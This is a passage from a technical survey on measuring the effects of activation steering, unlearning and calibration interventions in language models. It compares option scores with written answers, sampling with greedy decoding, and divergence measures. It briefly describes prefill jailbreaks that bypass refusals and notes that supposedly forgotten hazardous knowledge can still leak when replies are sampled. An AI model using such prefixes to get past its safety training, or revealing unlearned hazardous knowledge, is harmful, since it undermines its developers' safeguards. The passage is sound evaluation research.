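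The table covers the two strongest methods. One uses the average activation difference, as Tan and colleagues did, and the other uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell matching answers from non-matching ones. Each figure is the result of steering towards the behaviour minus the result of steering away from it. Figures for listed options are in percentage points of probability, and those for written answers are in rating points.

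| Behaviour | Options, average difference | Options, classifier | Written, average difference | Written, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 55.0 | 20.4 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 61.4 | 42.3 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 33.2 | 17.2 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 64.3 | 30.5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 50.4 | 22.7 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
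| Survival instinct | 39.6 | 8.6 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 35.6 | 20.0 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The average difference was the best steering method for all seven behaviours with listed options. With written answers, it was best for four and second to the classifier for the other three. The ranking of methods was therefore partly the same for listed options and written answers, but the ranking of behaviours by effect size was not. Steering with the average difference affected one-boxing least with listed options and most with written answers. It affected refusal most with listed options and second least with written answers.

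Even the partial agreement is weak evidence about individual vectors, because Im and Li built new vectors from full written answers for the open-ended test. They also tuned the steering strength for the multiple-choice test but fixed it at 1 in each direction for the open-ended one. The results give more support for choosing a method by its multiple-choice score than for assuming that a particular vector will work in both settings.

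The same study also found that, on multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the matching answer, steering with the average difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. The method helped so much on the other questions that it still had the best overall scores, so the averages hid these drops.

More recent results are also mixed. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) introduces a steering method and tests it mainly on open-ended text, but the method also ranked second on both models in a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, carried over well from answer options to generated text. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 with steering away from sycophancy, 2.29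 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it.

Refusal and hallucination did not follow this pattern. Steering away from refusal lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it also lowered the score, to 2.51. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The researchers removed 12 of the 288 sets of replies before judging because at least one reply in each did not end within 4,096 tokens. Neither a test based on a single answer token nor the average ratings of the remaining replies can detect this failure.

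### Side effects per unit of effect

The studies so far mostly test whether steering produces the intended behaviour. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measures what else steering changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that researchers can add to the residual stream, like a steering vector. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models.

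For each steered feature, Duan counted how many of a fixed set of features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05, then divided the count by the size of the change in the logits to get collateral per unit of effect. Duan also divided the KL divergence from the unsteered to the steered distribution by the size of the logit change. A logit difference between two answers would show neither the changes in later features nor the KL divergence.

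Duan tried to predict, before steering, which features would have few side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering the features predicted to be clean moved 0.209 later features per unit of effect, compared with 0.281 for those predicted to be messy. The logits changed by almost the same amount in both groups (12.82 and 12.85), so weaker steering does not explain the difference.

KL per unit of effect did not always agree with the count of features. In Pythia-70M, the clean and messy groups differed significantly in KL per unit of effect but not in collateral per unit of effect. In Gemma-2-2B, they differed significantly only in collateral per unit of effect. Measuring changes inside a model is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring changes in its output, or the reverse.

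The "effect" in these ratios is the size of the whole logit change (the square root of the sum of squared changes), not the intended effect. This measure ignores the tokens' probabilities, so a feature can have a large effect and almost no KL divergence. Its KL per unit of effect would then be very low, even if it did nothing useful.

The interventions were also weak. In GPT-2 small, the total logit change was about 3.5, or about 0.016 per token if spread evenly over 50,000 tokens. The average KL divergence rounded to 0.000 nats in GPT-2 small and was about 0.007 nats in Pythia. These results may not hold for steering strong enough to change what a model writes.

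*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also measures side effects inside the model, by how much steering unintentionally moves activations towards directions other than the target. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this movement had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy across six benchmarks, which supports using it as a warning of lost ability. But stronger steering could both increase the movement and lower accuracy, so the correlation may be less informative about vectors of equal strength.

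### Which behaviours changed?

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* extends steerability to many behaviours in written text. For each steered behaviour, the researchers generated replies to 96 prompts, with four samples at each of five strengths. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply for 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a line for each measured behaviour to show how its rating changed with steering strength. The result is a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

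The researchers kept the steering strength in a range where the text did not degenerate. They required, among other things, that the replies' perplexity under the unsteered model rise by no more than 20%. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, and a 20% rise means the average loss increases by about 0.18 nats per token.

Across three models, between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 rating points over the full range of strengths. In a small control experiment, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so adding an arbitrary vector to the activations does not explain side effects this large.

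Some effects were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clearer explanations of policies raised the rating for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the rating for giving examples by 0.92. Two behaviours could also affect each other in opposite directions. Steering the same model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

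KL divergence could not have shown that initiative was one of the behaviours that changed, or whether it rose or fell. A two-option question about each of the 67 behaviours could show the direction of change, but as with other multiple-choice tests, the model's choice may not match what it writes.

The matrix covers only the behaviours on its list, whereas KL divergence can detect a change that nobody anticipated. The matrix also depends on the judge. When a person rated examples of 15 behaviours, their ranking agreed with the judge's closely enough to meet the study's standard on only four. The matrix also requires a lot of generation, about 128,000 replies per model.

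There are also fewer separate problems than significant effects. A single pattern, in which replies become more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation in each matrix. If a vector makes replies longer, with more explanation and more examples, these changes are partly the same side effect. Length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so it does not explain the pattern alone.

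### Where to measure KL divergence

As with edited prompts, KL divergence on the prompts where steering is supposed to work includes the intended change. Suppose a model gives the matching option a probability of 0.20, the other option 0.75 and all other tokens 0.05. A vector that only swaps the first two probabilities still produces a KL divergence of 0.73 nats. A low divergence on this prompt would mean that the vector had failed to make the intended change.

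When a prompt lists the answer options, the three-term split can separate the intended change from the rest. All 0.73 nats fall in the answer term, and the mass and outside terms are zero. Open-ended prompts usually have no such answer set. A reply that starts with "Unfortunately" instead of "Sure" may be the refusal the researcher wanted, but a refusal can start in many other ways.

Divergence is more informative on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, because steering should not change the model's output on them. If a refusal vector changes the next-token distribution after "The capital of France is", all of the divergence is unintended. Researchers can use teacher forcing to measure divergence at every position of a reply written by the unsteered model. Even unintended divergence may be harmless, since it may only reflect a shift towards different wording.

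*AutoLexSteer* (2026) divides its prompts in this way, although it scores the replies instead of measuring KL divergence. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards refusal should raise the refusal score on harmful requests from its unsteered 0.46 while keeping the score on unrelated prompts close to the original 0.08. A rise on the unrelated prompts means the model has started refusing harmless requests.

Some behaviours have no unrelated prompts. A vector that makes a model more concise should affect nearly every reply, so its KL divergence will always include some intended change. Researchers then need something like the behaviour matrix to tell whether the replies have only become shorter or have also lost accuracy or warnings.

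### Comparing two vectors at the same effect

Two steering vectors at the same strength setting can differ in how strongly they affect the model, because they may differ in length and in how much the model responds to them. A fair comparison requires adjusting each vector's strength until the intended effects match, then measuring the side effects. Dividing each vector's side effects by its intended effect, instead of matching the intended effects, can give the wrong answer.

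The table shows an invented example. Effect is the rise in the logit difference on the target questions, and KL divergence is averaged over unrelated prompts.

| | Vector 1, strength 1 | Vector 2, strength 1 | Vector 2, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (logits) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| KL per unit of effect | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

At strength 1, vector 2 causes less divergence than vector 1, both in total and per unit of effect. But vector 2 has to be twice as strong to match vector 1's effect, and it then causes 50% more divergence than vector 1. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small logit changes, so doubling the strength quadruples the divergence but only doubles the intended effect.

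Collateral per unit of effect can depend on steering strength too. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2 small from 0.5 to 1, this ratio rose from 0.76 to 1.71 for the features predicted to be clean. Stronger steering moves more features past the fixed threshold of 0.05, so steering the same features looks more than twice as harmful per unit of effect.

Dividing KL divergence by the square of the effect would correct the ranking in the invented example (0.02 for vector 1 and 0.03 for vector 2). For larger changes, it is safer to measure both vectors at several strengths and find the strength at which each produces the chosen effect. Researchers can then run the side-effect tests at those strengths and repeat the comparison at other effect sizes in case the ranking changes. If the claim is about written text, they should match the vectors on a score of the text instead of the logit difference.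 They should also report how many prompts each vector moved the wrong way, since two vectors can have the same average effect and very different failure rates.

Researchers need to check that feature groups match after steering, because their actual effects can differ from the predicted ones. Duan selected groups with similar predicted effects, but in Pythia-70M the actual logit change was 37.6 for the clean group and 32.9 for the messy group. Duan is therefore cautious about comparing the groups' side effects in that model.

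Another approach is to set a limit on damage and compare the intended effects. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a system prompt telling it to be dishonest, then tried to restore its honesty with three steering methods. For each method, they chose the settings that scored highest on honesty while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level.

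All three methods made the model more honest, with scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 and similar coherence. But the method that added the same vector to every token damaged the model's general abilities most and produced much more repetition in long conversations than the other two, which changed only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. Limiting the loss of coherence in single replies therefore did not make the methods equally safe.

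Two interventions with the same effect on the answer may also work in different ways. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. They compared steering's effect on the right answer's margin with that of copying activations from a run with correct examples into all the remaining layers. Steering achieved 54% of the copying effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical activation difference between runs with and without correct examples. The vectors had almost no effect when scaled down to that typical length. The margin alone would not have shown that steering worked only by pushing the activations much further than the model's own processing does.

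## Where does probability go when it leaves the answer tokens, and what does the model then write?

Probability that leaves the answer tokens can go to another spelling of the same answer, to an opening such as "Sure", to a refusal or to incoherent text. These outcomes are very different for the reader, but neither a score computed only from the answer tokens nor KL divergence can distinguish them. Researchers have to look at which tokens gained probability and often at the text the model goes on to write.

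### Four destinations

Suppose a model answering a two-option question gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.30, and "a", "Sure", "Sorry" and "of" 0.025 each. An intervention lowers "A" to 0.20 and "B" to 0.10, and all the lost probability goes to one of the other four tokens. If "a" gains it, the model gives its answer in lower case. If "Sure" gains it, an answer probably follows a few words later. "Sorry" probably starts a refusal, and "of" makes no sense as the start of a reply.

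Many studies renormalise over the options, which means dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options (the answer mass). Here "A" has two thirds of that total both before and after the intervention, whichever token gained probability. The renormalised scores therefore cannot show leakage, which is the fall in answer mass. KL divergence does reflect the change, but it is 0.91 nats in all four cases. Its three-term split is also the same each time, with 0.79 nats in the mass term and 0.11 in the outside term.

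Renormalising can also hide a change in the answer itself. If "a" counts as "A", then in the case where "a" gains probability, the first option rises from 0.625 to 0.825 and the second falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The model's preference for the first option grows from about 2:1 to about 8:1, but the renormalised score for the two capital letters does not change.

Listing the tokens that gained most would be enough in this example, but a single token is often ambiguous. "I" can begin "I believe the answer is A" or "I can't answer that". Even an option letter may not be an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token score would count as choosing A.

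### How often option scores and written answers disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the disagreement between first-token probabilities and written answers in six chat models. They used 414 survey questions about public issues and showed each question ten times with the options in different orders. For each showing, they recorded the option with the highest first-token probability and the option the model chose in its written reply. A classifier they had trained on hand-labelled replies identified the written choices with 99% accuracy.

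The option with the highest first-token score differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals accounted for much of this, since the smaller model declined to answer about half of the questions, but a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the instructions included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", C had the highest first-token score about 85% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

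Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, and told the models to reply with a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-70b | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
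| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Comparing accuracies understates how often option scores and written answers disagree. For Mistral-7b v0.1, the two methods give different choices on 15.1% of the questions, but their accuracies are within a point of each other because the mismatches raise accuracy about as often as they lower it. A study that checks its option scores against written answers should therefore compare the choices question by question.

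*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found an even larger gap. Gemma-7b scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer, with a mismatch rate of 56.8%. This was partly because Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:" and the Llama2 models began with a space, so the letter came one or two tokens after the scored position. Scoring the later position made the results slightly more stable, but written answers were still more stable.

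They measured stability by reordering the options and calculating the entropy of the resulting answers, which is zero if the model always picks the same one. Gemma's answers had an entropy of 0.87 when taken from the first token and 0.56 when taken from the written text. For Mistral-7b v0.2, whose first token rarely disagreed with its written answer, the entropy was 0.52 either way.

These models are now old, and the larger ones followed the format much better. But an intervention can damage a model's ability to follow a format, so a low mismatch rate before it does not guarantee a low one afterward.

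### Writing the start of the answer for the model

Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from them as if it had generated them. Cappelletti and colleagues inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then scored the next token as usual. They tested eight chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 multiple-choice tests.

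Prefilling raised average accuracy for every model, by between 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). Using the prompt to ask for only a letter was less reliable. It raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, compared with 72.1% with prefilling, but it lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%.

The researchers also ran the models without restricting the vocabulary, to see how often the most probable token was an option letter. The table shows the MMLU results for four models, next to the usual accuracy, which is calculated among the options only.

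| Model | Top token is an option | With prefilling | Accuracy among options | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Prefilling almost eliminated invalid first tokens for Llama, but Phi-4 still started with something other than an option on more than half of the questions. On a test of social reasoning, prefilling slightly reduced Mistral-Nemo's share of valid first tokens, from 56.5% to 53.9%.

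On MMLU, the number of different tokens that followed a valid letter in Llama's output also fell to about an eighth of what it had been. This suggests that the letters became less ambiguous, because fewer of them began a sentence like "A possible answer could be C".

Prefilling comes from attacks on safety training, in which a prefix such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If an ablation or a steering vector makes a model refuse more often, prefilling may suppress those refusals and make the intervention look harmless. It is safest to report both the answer mass without the prefix and the option scores with it.

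### When option scores are still informative

The table also contains the best evidence for using option scores. Without prefilling, Llama's most probable first token was an option letter on only 9.5% of the questions, yet the highest-scoring letter was right 63.1% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The relative probabilities of the letters clearly carried information about the right answer, even though the model would usually have written something else first. Option scores are not always reliable, though, since Gemma-2-9B's 33.9% was less than half the accuracy the model could reach.

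In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) ask the model for a single letter and compare the options' probabilities at the first position. They argue that the relative probabilities are meaningful as long as the model is reasonably good at following instructions, even if it would have opened with "The answer is". The method is also fast, because it needs one pass through the model and no generated text.

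They add the probabilities of equivalent tokens, such as "a" and "A", before choosing the top answer, and this changed the top answer in many cases. For example, if "B" has a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.25, "a" 0.20 and "b" 0.05, then "B" is the most probable token, but A is the more probable answer, by 0.45 to 0.35.

The probabilities of an answer's different spellings should be added. Easley and Farquhar describe their procedure as summing logits, although their example sums probabilities. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which gives an answer a low score if any of its spellings is rare. If "A" has probability 0.40, "a" 0.001, "B" 0.15 and "b" 0.10, the model is more likely to answer A, but summing the logits would rank B higher.

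Some evidence from stronger models also supports option scores. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the moral of a fable from five options. On a sample of 100 fables, Llama 3.3 70B was right 70.0% of the time when they sampled its answer and 71.0% when they took the most probable option. GPT-4o was right 83.0% and 81.5% of the time, and both models' differences were within the variation between runs. This is a weak test of whether option scores agree with longer replies, because the sampled answer was also just the first token.

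A renormalised option score is the conditional probability of an option, given that the next token is one of the letters. When an intervention lowers the answer mass from 0.95 to 0.05, the score can still help locate knowledge in the model, but it describes a case that now rarely occurs.

### Rare outputs and long replies

Even a complete next-token distribution can give a misleading impression of what a model will write. If an intervention raises the probability of a harmful first token from 0.0001 to 0.01 and scales the others down by the same factor, the KL divergence is only 0.0095 nats and the logit difference between the answers does not change. But the chance of seeing that token at least once in 100 sampled replies rises from 1% to 63%.

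Small differences also compound over a long reply. Suppose the original and changed models have the same most probable token at 99% of positions. If the mismatches were independent, a greedy reply of 200 tokens would match from start to finish only 13% of the time. One early mismatch can change the rest of the reply.

KL divergence can account for the length of a reply, because the chain rule also applies to whole texts. The divergence between the two models' distributions over complete replies is the sum of the average divergences at each position, measured along replies sampled from the original model. Even a small average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens.

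### Sampling from models that should have forgotten

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. It is a good test of evaluation methods because a single correct answer can count as a failure of the unlearning. Researchers usually check for residual knowledge with greedy decoding, so they may never see an answer that would appear in one of ten sampled replies.

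Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled many replies to each question. They counted how many revealed the supposedly forgotten information and calculated an upper confidence bound on the probability that another reply would. For example, if none of 1,024 replies reveals any of it, the 95% bound is 0.29%.

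One test model was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With greedy decoding, it seemed to have forgotten them. With sampling, the upper bound on the probability of revealing the answer exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. This rules out the conclusion that the knowledge was gone, although the model may have revealed the answer less than 10% of the time on some of those questions, because an upper bound is higher than the best estimate.

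Scholten and colleagues also compared unlearning methods on a question about a fictional author, with 1,024 replies per method. Pairs of methods whose greedy replies were equally close to the forgotten answer had very different spreads of sampled replies. Outside unlearning, in three models that they tested with harmful requests, sampled replies were on average more toxic than greedy ones.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this idea into a score for repeated attempts. Despite its name, the score measures residual knowledge and has nothing to do with the answer mass. It is the expected score of the most revealing reply out of k. They generate 200 replies per question, and if c of them contain the answer, they estimate the chance that at least one of k replies does as

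1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two correct replies out of 200 give a score of 0.01 for k = 1 and 0.87 for k = 128.

The main experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model about all 200 and then made it unlearn 20 of them. An automatic classifier checked whether each reply implied the reference answer. The table shows the average score on questions about those 20 authors, with unrestricted sampling. The retrained model is a control whose training data left out those 20.

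| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

GradDiff trains the model to do badly on the forgotten answers and well on the others. NPO also makes the forgotten answers less likely, but its objective is designed to do less damage. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty, which makes replies about the forgotten authors less varied but gave no improvement here.

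These scores can only be interpreted by comparison with the retrained model, which is the control. It had nothing to forget but still scored 0.622 with 128 attempts, presumably because some answers are easy to guess and the classifier makes mistakes. Only the gap of 0.123 between NPO's score of 0.745 and the control's is therefore evidence of residual knowledge. BLUR-NPO scored below the control.

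The same thing happened in an example from a set of news articles, where the question was which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. NPO's greedy reply was irrelevant, but the most revealing of 64 sampled replies gave the right number, 669. The most revealing reply from the model that had never seen the article also gave 669.

RULE, the new method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing replies to the material to be unlearned. Its score of 0.041 is useful if the aim is to stop an answer from appearing. But a model that had never been trained on text about the authors would guess correctly much more often, so the score does not show that RULE returned the model to how it would be without that training.

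A single sampled token can lead a model to reveal an answer that its greedy reply does not. In one of the paper's examples, the model rarely starts its answer with the digit "1", but when sampling picks that digit, the remaining tokens of the forgotten answer become very likely and the model completes it. A next-token divergence measured before the digit would barely reflect this.

Sampling settings strongly affect the scores for the same reason. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. On TOFU, scores hardly rose with more attempts when p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. When p was 1, they rose even at a low temperature. An unlearned model that looks safe under one setting may therefore be unsafe under another.

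Option scores can also fail in the opposite way, making a broken model look as if it had lost only the targeted knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues applied NPO to Zephyr-7B to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Its accuracy on four-option questions was 26%, about chance. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, so the 26% had come from comparing options that the model mostly avoided when it had another choice. Without any options, it wrote gibberish. A judge looking only for hazardous information gave that gibberish a perfect score too, so tests of residual knowledge need a separate check that the text is coherent.

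### Comparing what two models write

Sampling is effective when researchers know what they are looking for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, introduce a method for finding differences that nobody specified in advance. It compares the free-form replies of the original and changed models in several steps:

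1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups by theme, and have both models reply to each prompt with the same sampling settings.
2. Set some of the prompts in each group aside for testing. Show a language model (GPT-5) 20 replies from each model on the remaining prompts, and ask it to describe how the two sets differ in content. This description is the hypothesis.
3. Give the hypothesis to a second language model (Qwen3) with one of the replies set aside, without revealing which model wrote it. The second model rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits each side of the description.
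4. Repeat this for 120 to 400 replies, and test whether the ratings separate the two models better than chance would.
5. Correct for the number of hypotheses tested, and have GPT-5 summarise the themes that recur among those that pass.

The AUC measures separation as the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the original model gets a higher "original" rating than a randomly chosen reply from the changed one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

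Pope and colleagues applied the method to three changed models: a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a Llama model after ten ROME edits, and the Harry Potter model that Scholten and colleagues had tested. The prompts came from Persona (statements expressing 135 traits and views), BOLD (the openings of Wikipedia sentences) and TruthfulQA. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

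| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.58–0.59 |

The editing result shows most clearly what an answer-token score can miss. The ten edits hardly changed the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the Persona statements, but in longer replies the edited model often ignored the prompt and wrote about politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. It also described entertainers as political figures, turned conversations into assessments with rating scales, and more readily justified harm or deception. One of the edits had changed the theatre director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, which probably explains part of the drift.

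The distilled model kept to the question more closely than the original did, as expected after training on step-by-step reasoning. Less predictably, it also more often described itself as an AI without personal goals, supported human oversight and rejected harmful statements. The original sometimes endorsed secrecy or gaining power. Pope and colleagues suggest that the distilled model acquired these attitudes along with the reasoning, because DeepSeek's developers had trained their model on human feedback.

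The Harry Potter model differed from the original model mainly when completing sentences about real people and things. It left blanks, repeated the prompt or gave vague and incorrect details. These effects were mild, with no AUC above 0.644. They appeared on prompts unrelated to the books, so they are off-target effects and do not conflict with the residual knowledge that Scholten and colleagues found.

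Several parts of the procedure guard against false positives. Each hypothesis is tested on replies to different prompts from those used to generate it, and the second language model is not told which model wrote them. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the accepted hypotheses on average, or about 2 of the 41 for editing on Persona. The unlearned model produced no accepted hypotheses on Persona, even though Pope and colleagues used 400 replies per hypothesis for it and 200 for editing. This is reassuring, but comparing two batches of replies from the same unchanged model would be a stricter check, since any accepted hypothesis would then be false.

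Pope and colleagues also tested whether the method finds real differences. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism, and compared it with an uninstructed copy on prompts about other subjects. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups revealed it. Some personas were much harder to find. Only 10% of the groups revealed opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model did not readily adopt that persona.

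Hypotheses that did not identify the persona still separated the two copies well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that did. A hypothesis can therefore pass the test without describing the underlying change. Each hypothesis usually combines several differences, and the test shows only that the whole description helps tell the two copies apart. The summaries of recurring themes have no statistical test of their own.

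The method costs about nine cents per hypothesis, excluding the cost of generating the replies, but it is unsuited to detecting rare behaviour. Suppose the changed model writes something alarming in one reply out of 1,000 and is otherwise identical to the original. Even a judge that always recognised the alarming reply would reach an AUC of only 0.5005, where chance is 0.5. Reliably detecting that difference would take more than 8 million ratings, according to the paper's sample-size formula.

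## Can an intervention change a model's confidence without changing its answer?

An intervention that divides all of a model's logits by the same positive number changes the probability of the most probable answer but not which answer that is, because every token keeps its rank. Some neurons in real models have nearly this effect. Researchers can also steer the confidence a model states in words without changing its answer. The logit difference and KL divergence can both detect a change in confidence, but neither measures whether the new confidence better matches how often the model is right.

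### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. "Confidence" can mean the probability the model assigns to its answer, or the number or phrase it writes when someone asks how sure it is. A model can be well calibrated in one sense but not the other.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

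ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is the best possible value for both measures. The table shows a model that gets six out of ten answers right, at two levels of confidence.

| Confidence in every answer | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
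|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 |

Lowering the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 improves both measures here. If nine of the answers had been right, the same change would have raised the ECE from 0 to 0.30 and the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.18. The KL divergence could be identical in the two cases, because it does not depend on which answers are right. Measuring calibration requires questions with known answers.

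A model can have an ECE of zero even when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the second row of the table, the model is equally confident in both. If it instead had a confidence of 1 in the six right answers and 0 in the four wrong ones, its ECE would still be zero, but its Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0. The Brier score therefore also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC that Pope and colleagues used, measures only this separation. It is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

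### Dividing every logit by two

The table shows the effect of halving all the logits behind the five-token distribution used earlier. Entropy, the average negative log-probability, is higher when the probability is more spread out.

| | Before | Logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| them | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| John | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| it | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Logit difference | 2.30 | 1.15 |
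| Entropy (nats) | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0.107 |

The ranking of the tokens is the same, so accuracy does not change and greedy decoding still picks "Mary", but sampling would pick the wrong name about twice as often as before.

The logit difference falls by half, but it would fall just as far if the evidence for "Mary" had weakened. If an ablation lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1.15 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the logit difference is again 1.15, but "Mary" now has a probability of 0.32 and "the" has 0.34, so the model would no longer write a name. The three-term split of the KL divergence does not identify a uniform rescaling either, because the mass, answer and outside terms all contribute (0.043, 0.049 and 0.014). Plotting the new logits against the old ones is more useful, because after a uniform rescaling the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the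 scaling factor.

Researchers use the same operation to repair calibration. In temperature scaling, they divide the logits by a temperature chosen to minimise ECE on labelled questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o on four-option factual questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The best temperature was 4.1, which turns odds of 60 to 1 into about 2.7 to 1, and the resulting ECE was 0.046.

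Kumaran and colleagues state that temperature scaling preserves the order of confidence values and therefore leaves AUROC unchanged. The order is always preserved with two options, but not always with four. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, and those of another 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. The model is slightly more confident about the second question. Halving the logits reverses this, lowering its confidence to 0.44 on the first question and 0.38 on the second. Rescaling can therefore change which questions the model is most confident about, even though it never changes the order of the options within a question.

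### Neurons that rescale the logits

Most transformers pass the final residual stream through a normalisation layer, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. LayerNorm, one version of this layer, uses the standard deviation of the vector's entries. An output matrix then converts the result into logits. If a neuron doubles the standard deviation by writing in directions that the output matrix ignores, normalisation halves the rest of the vector, and the logits halve too, apart from any fixed offsets.

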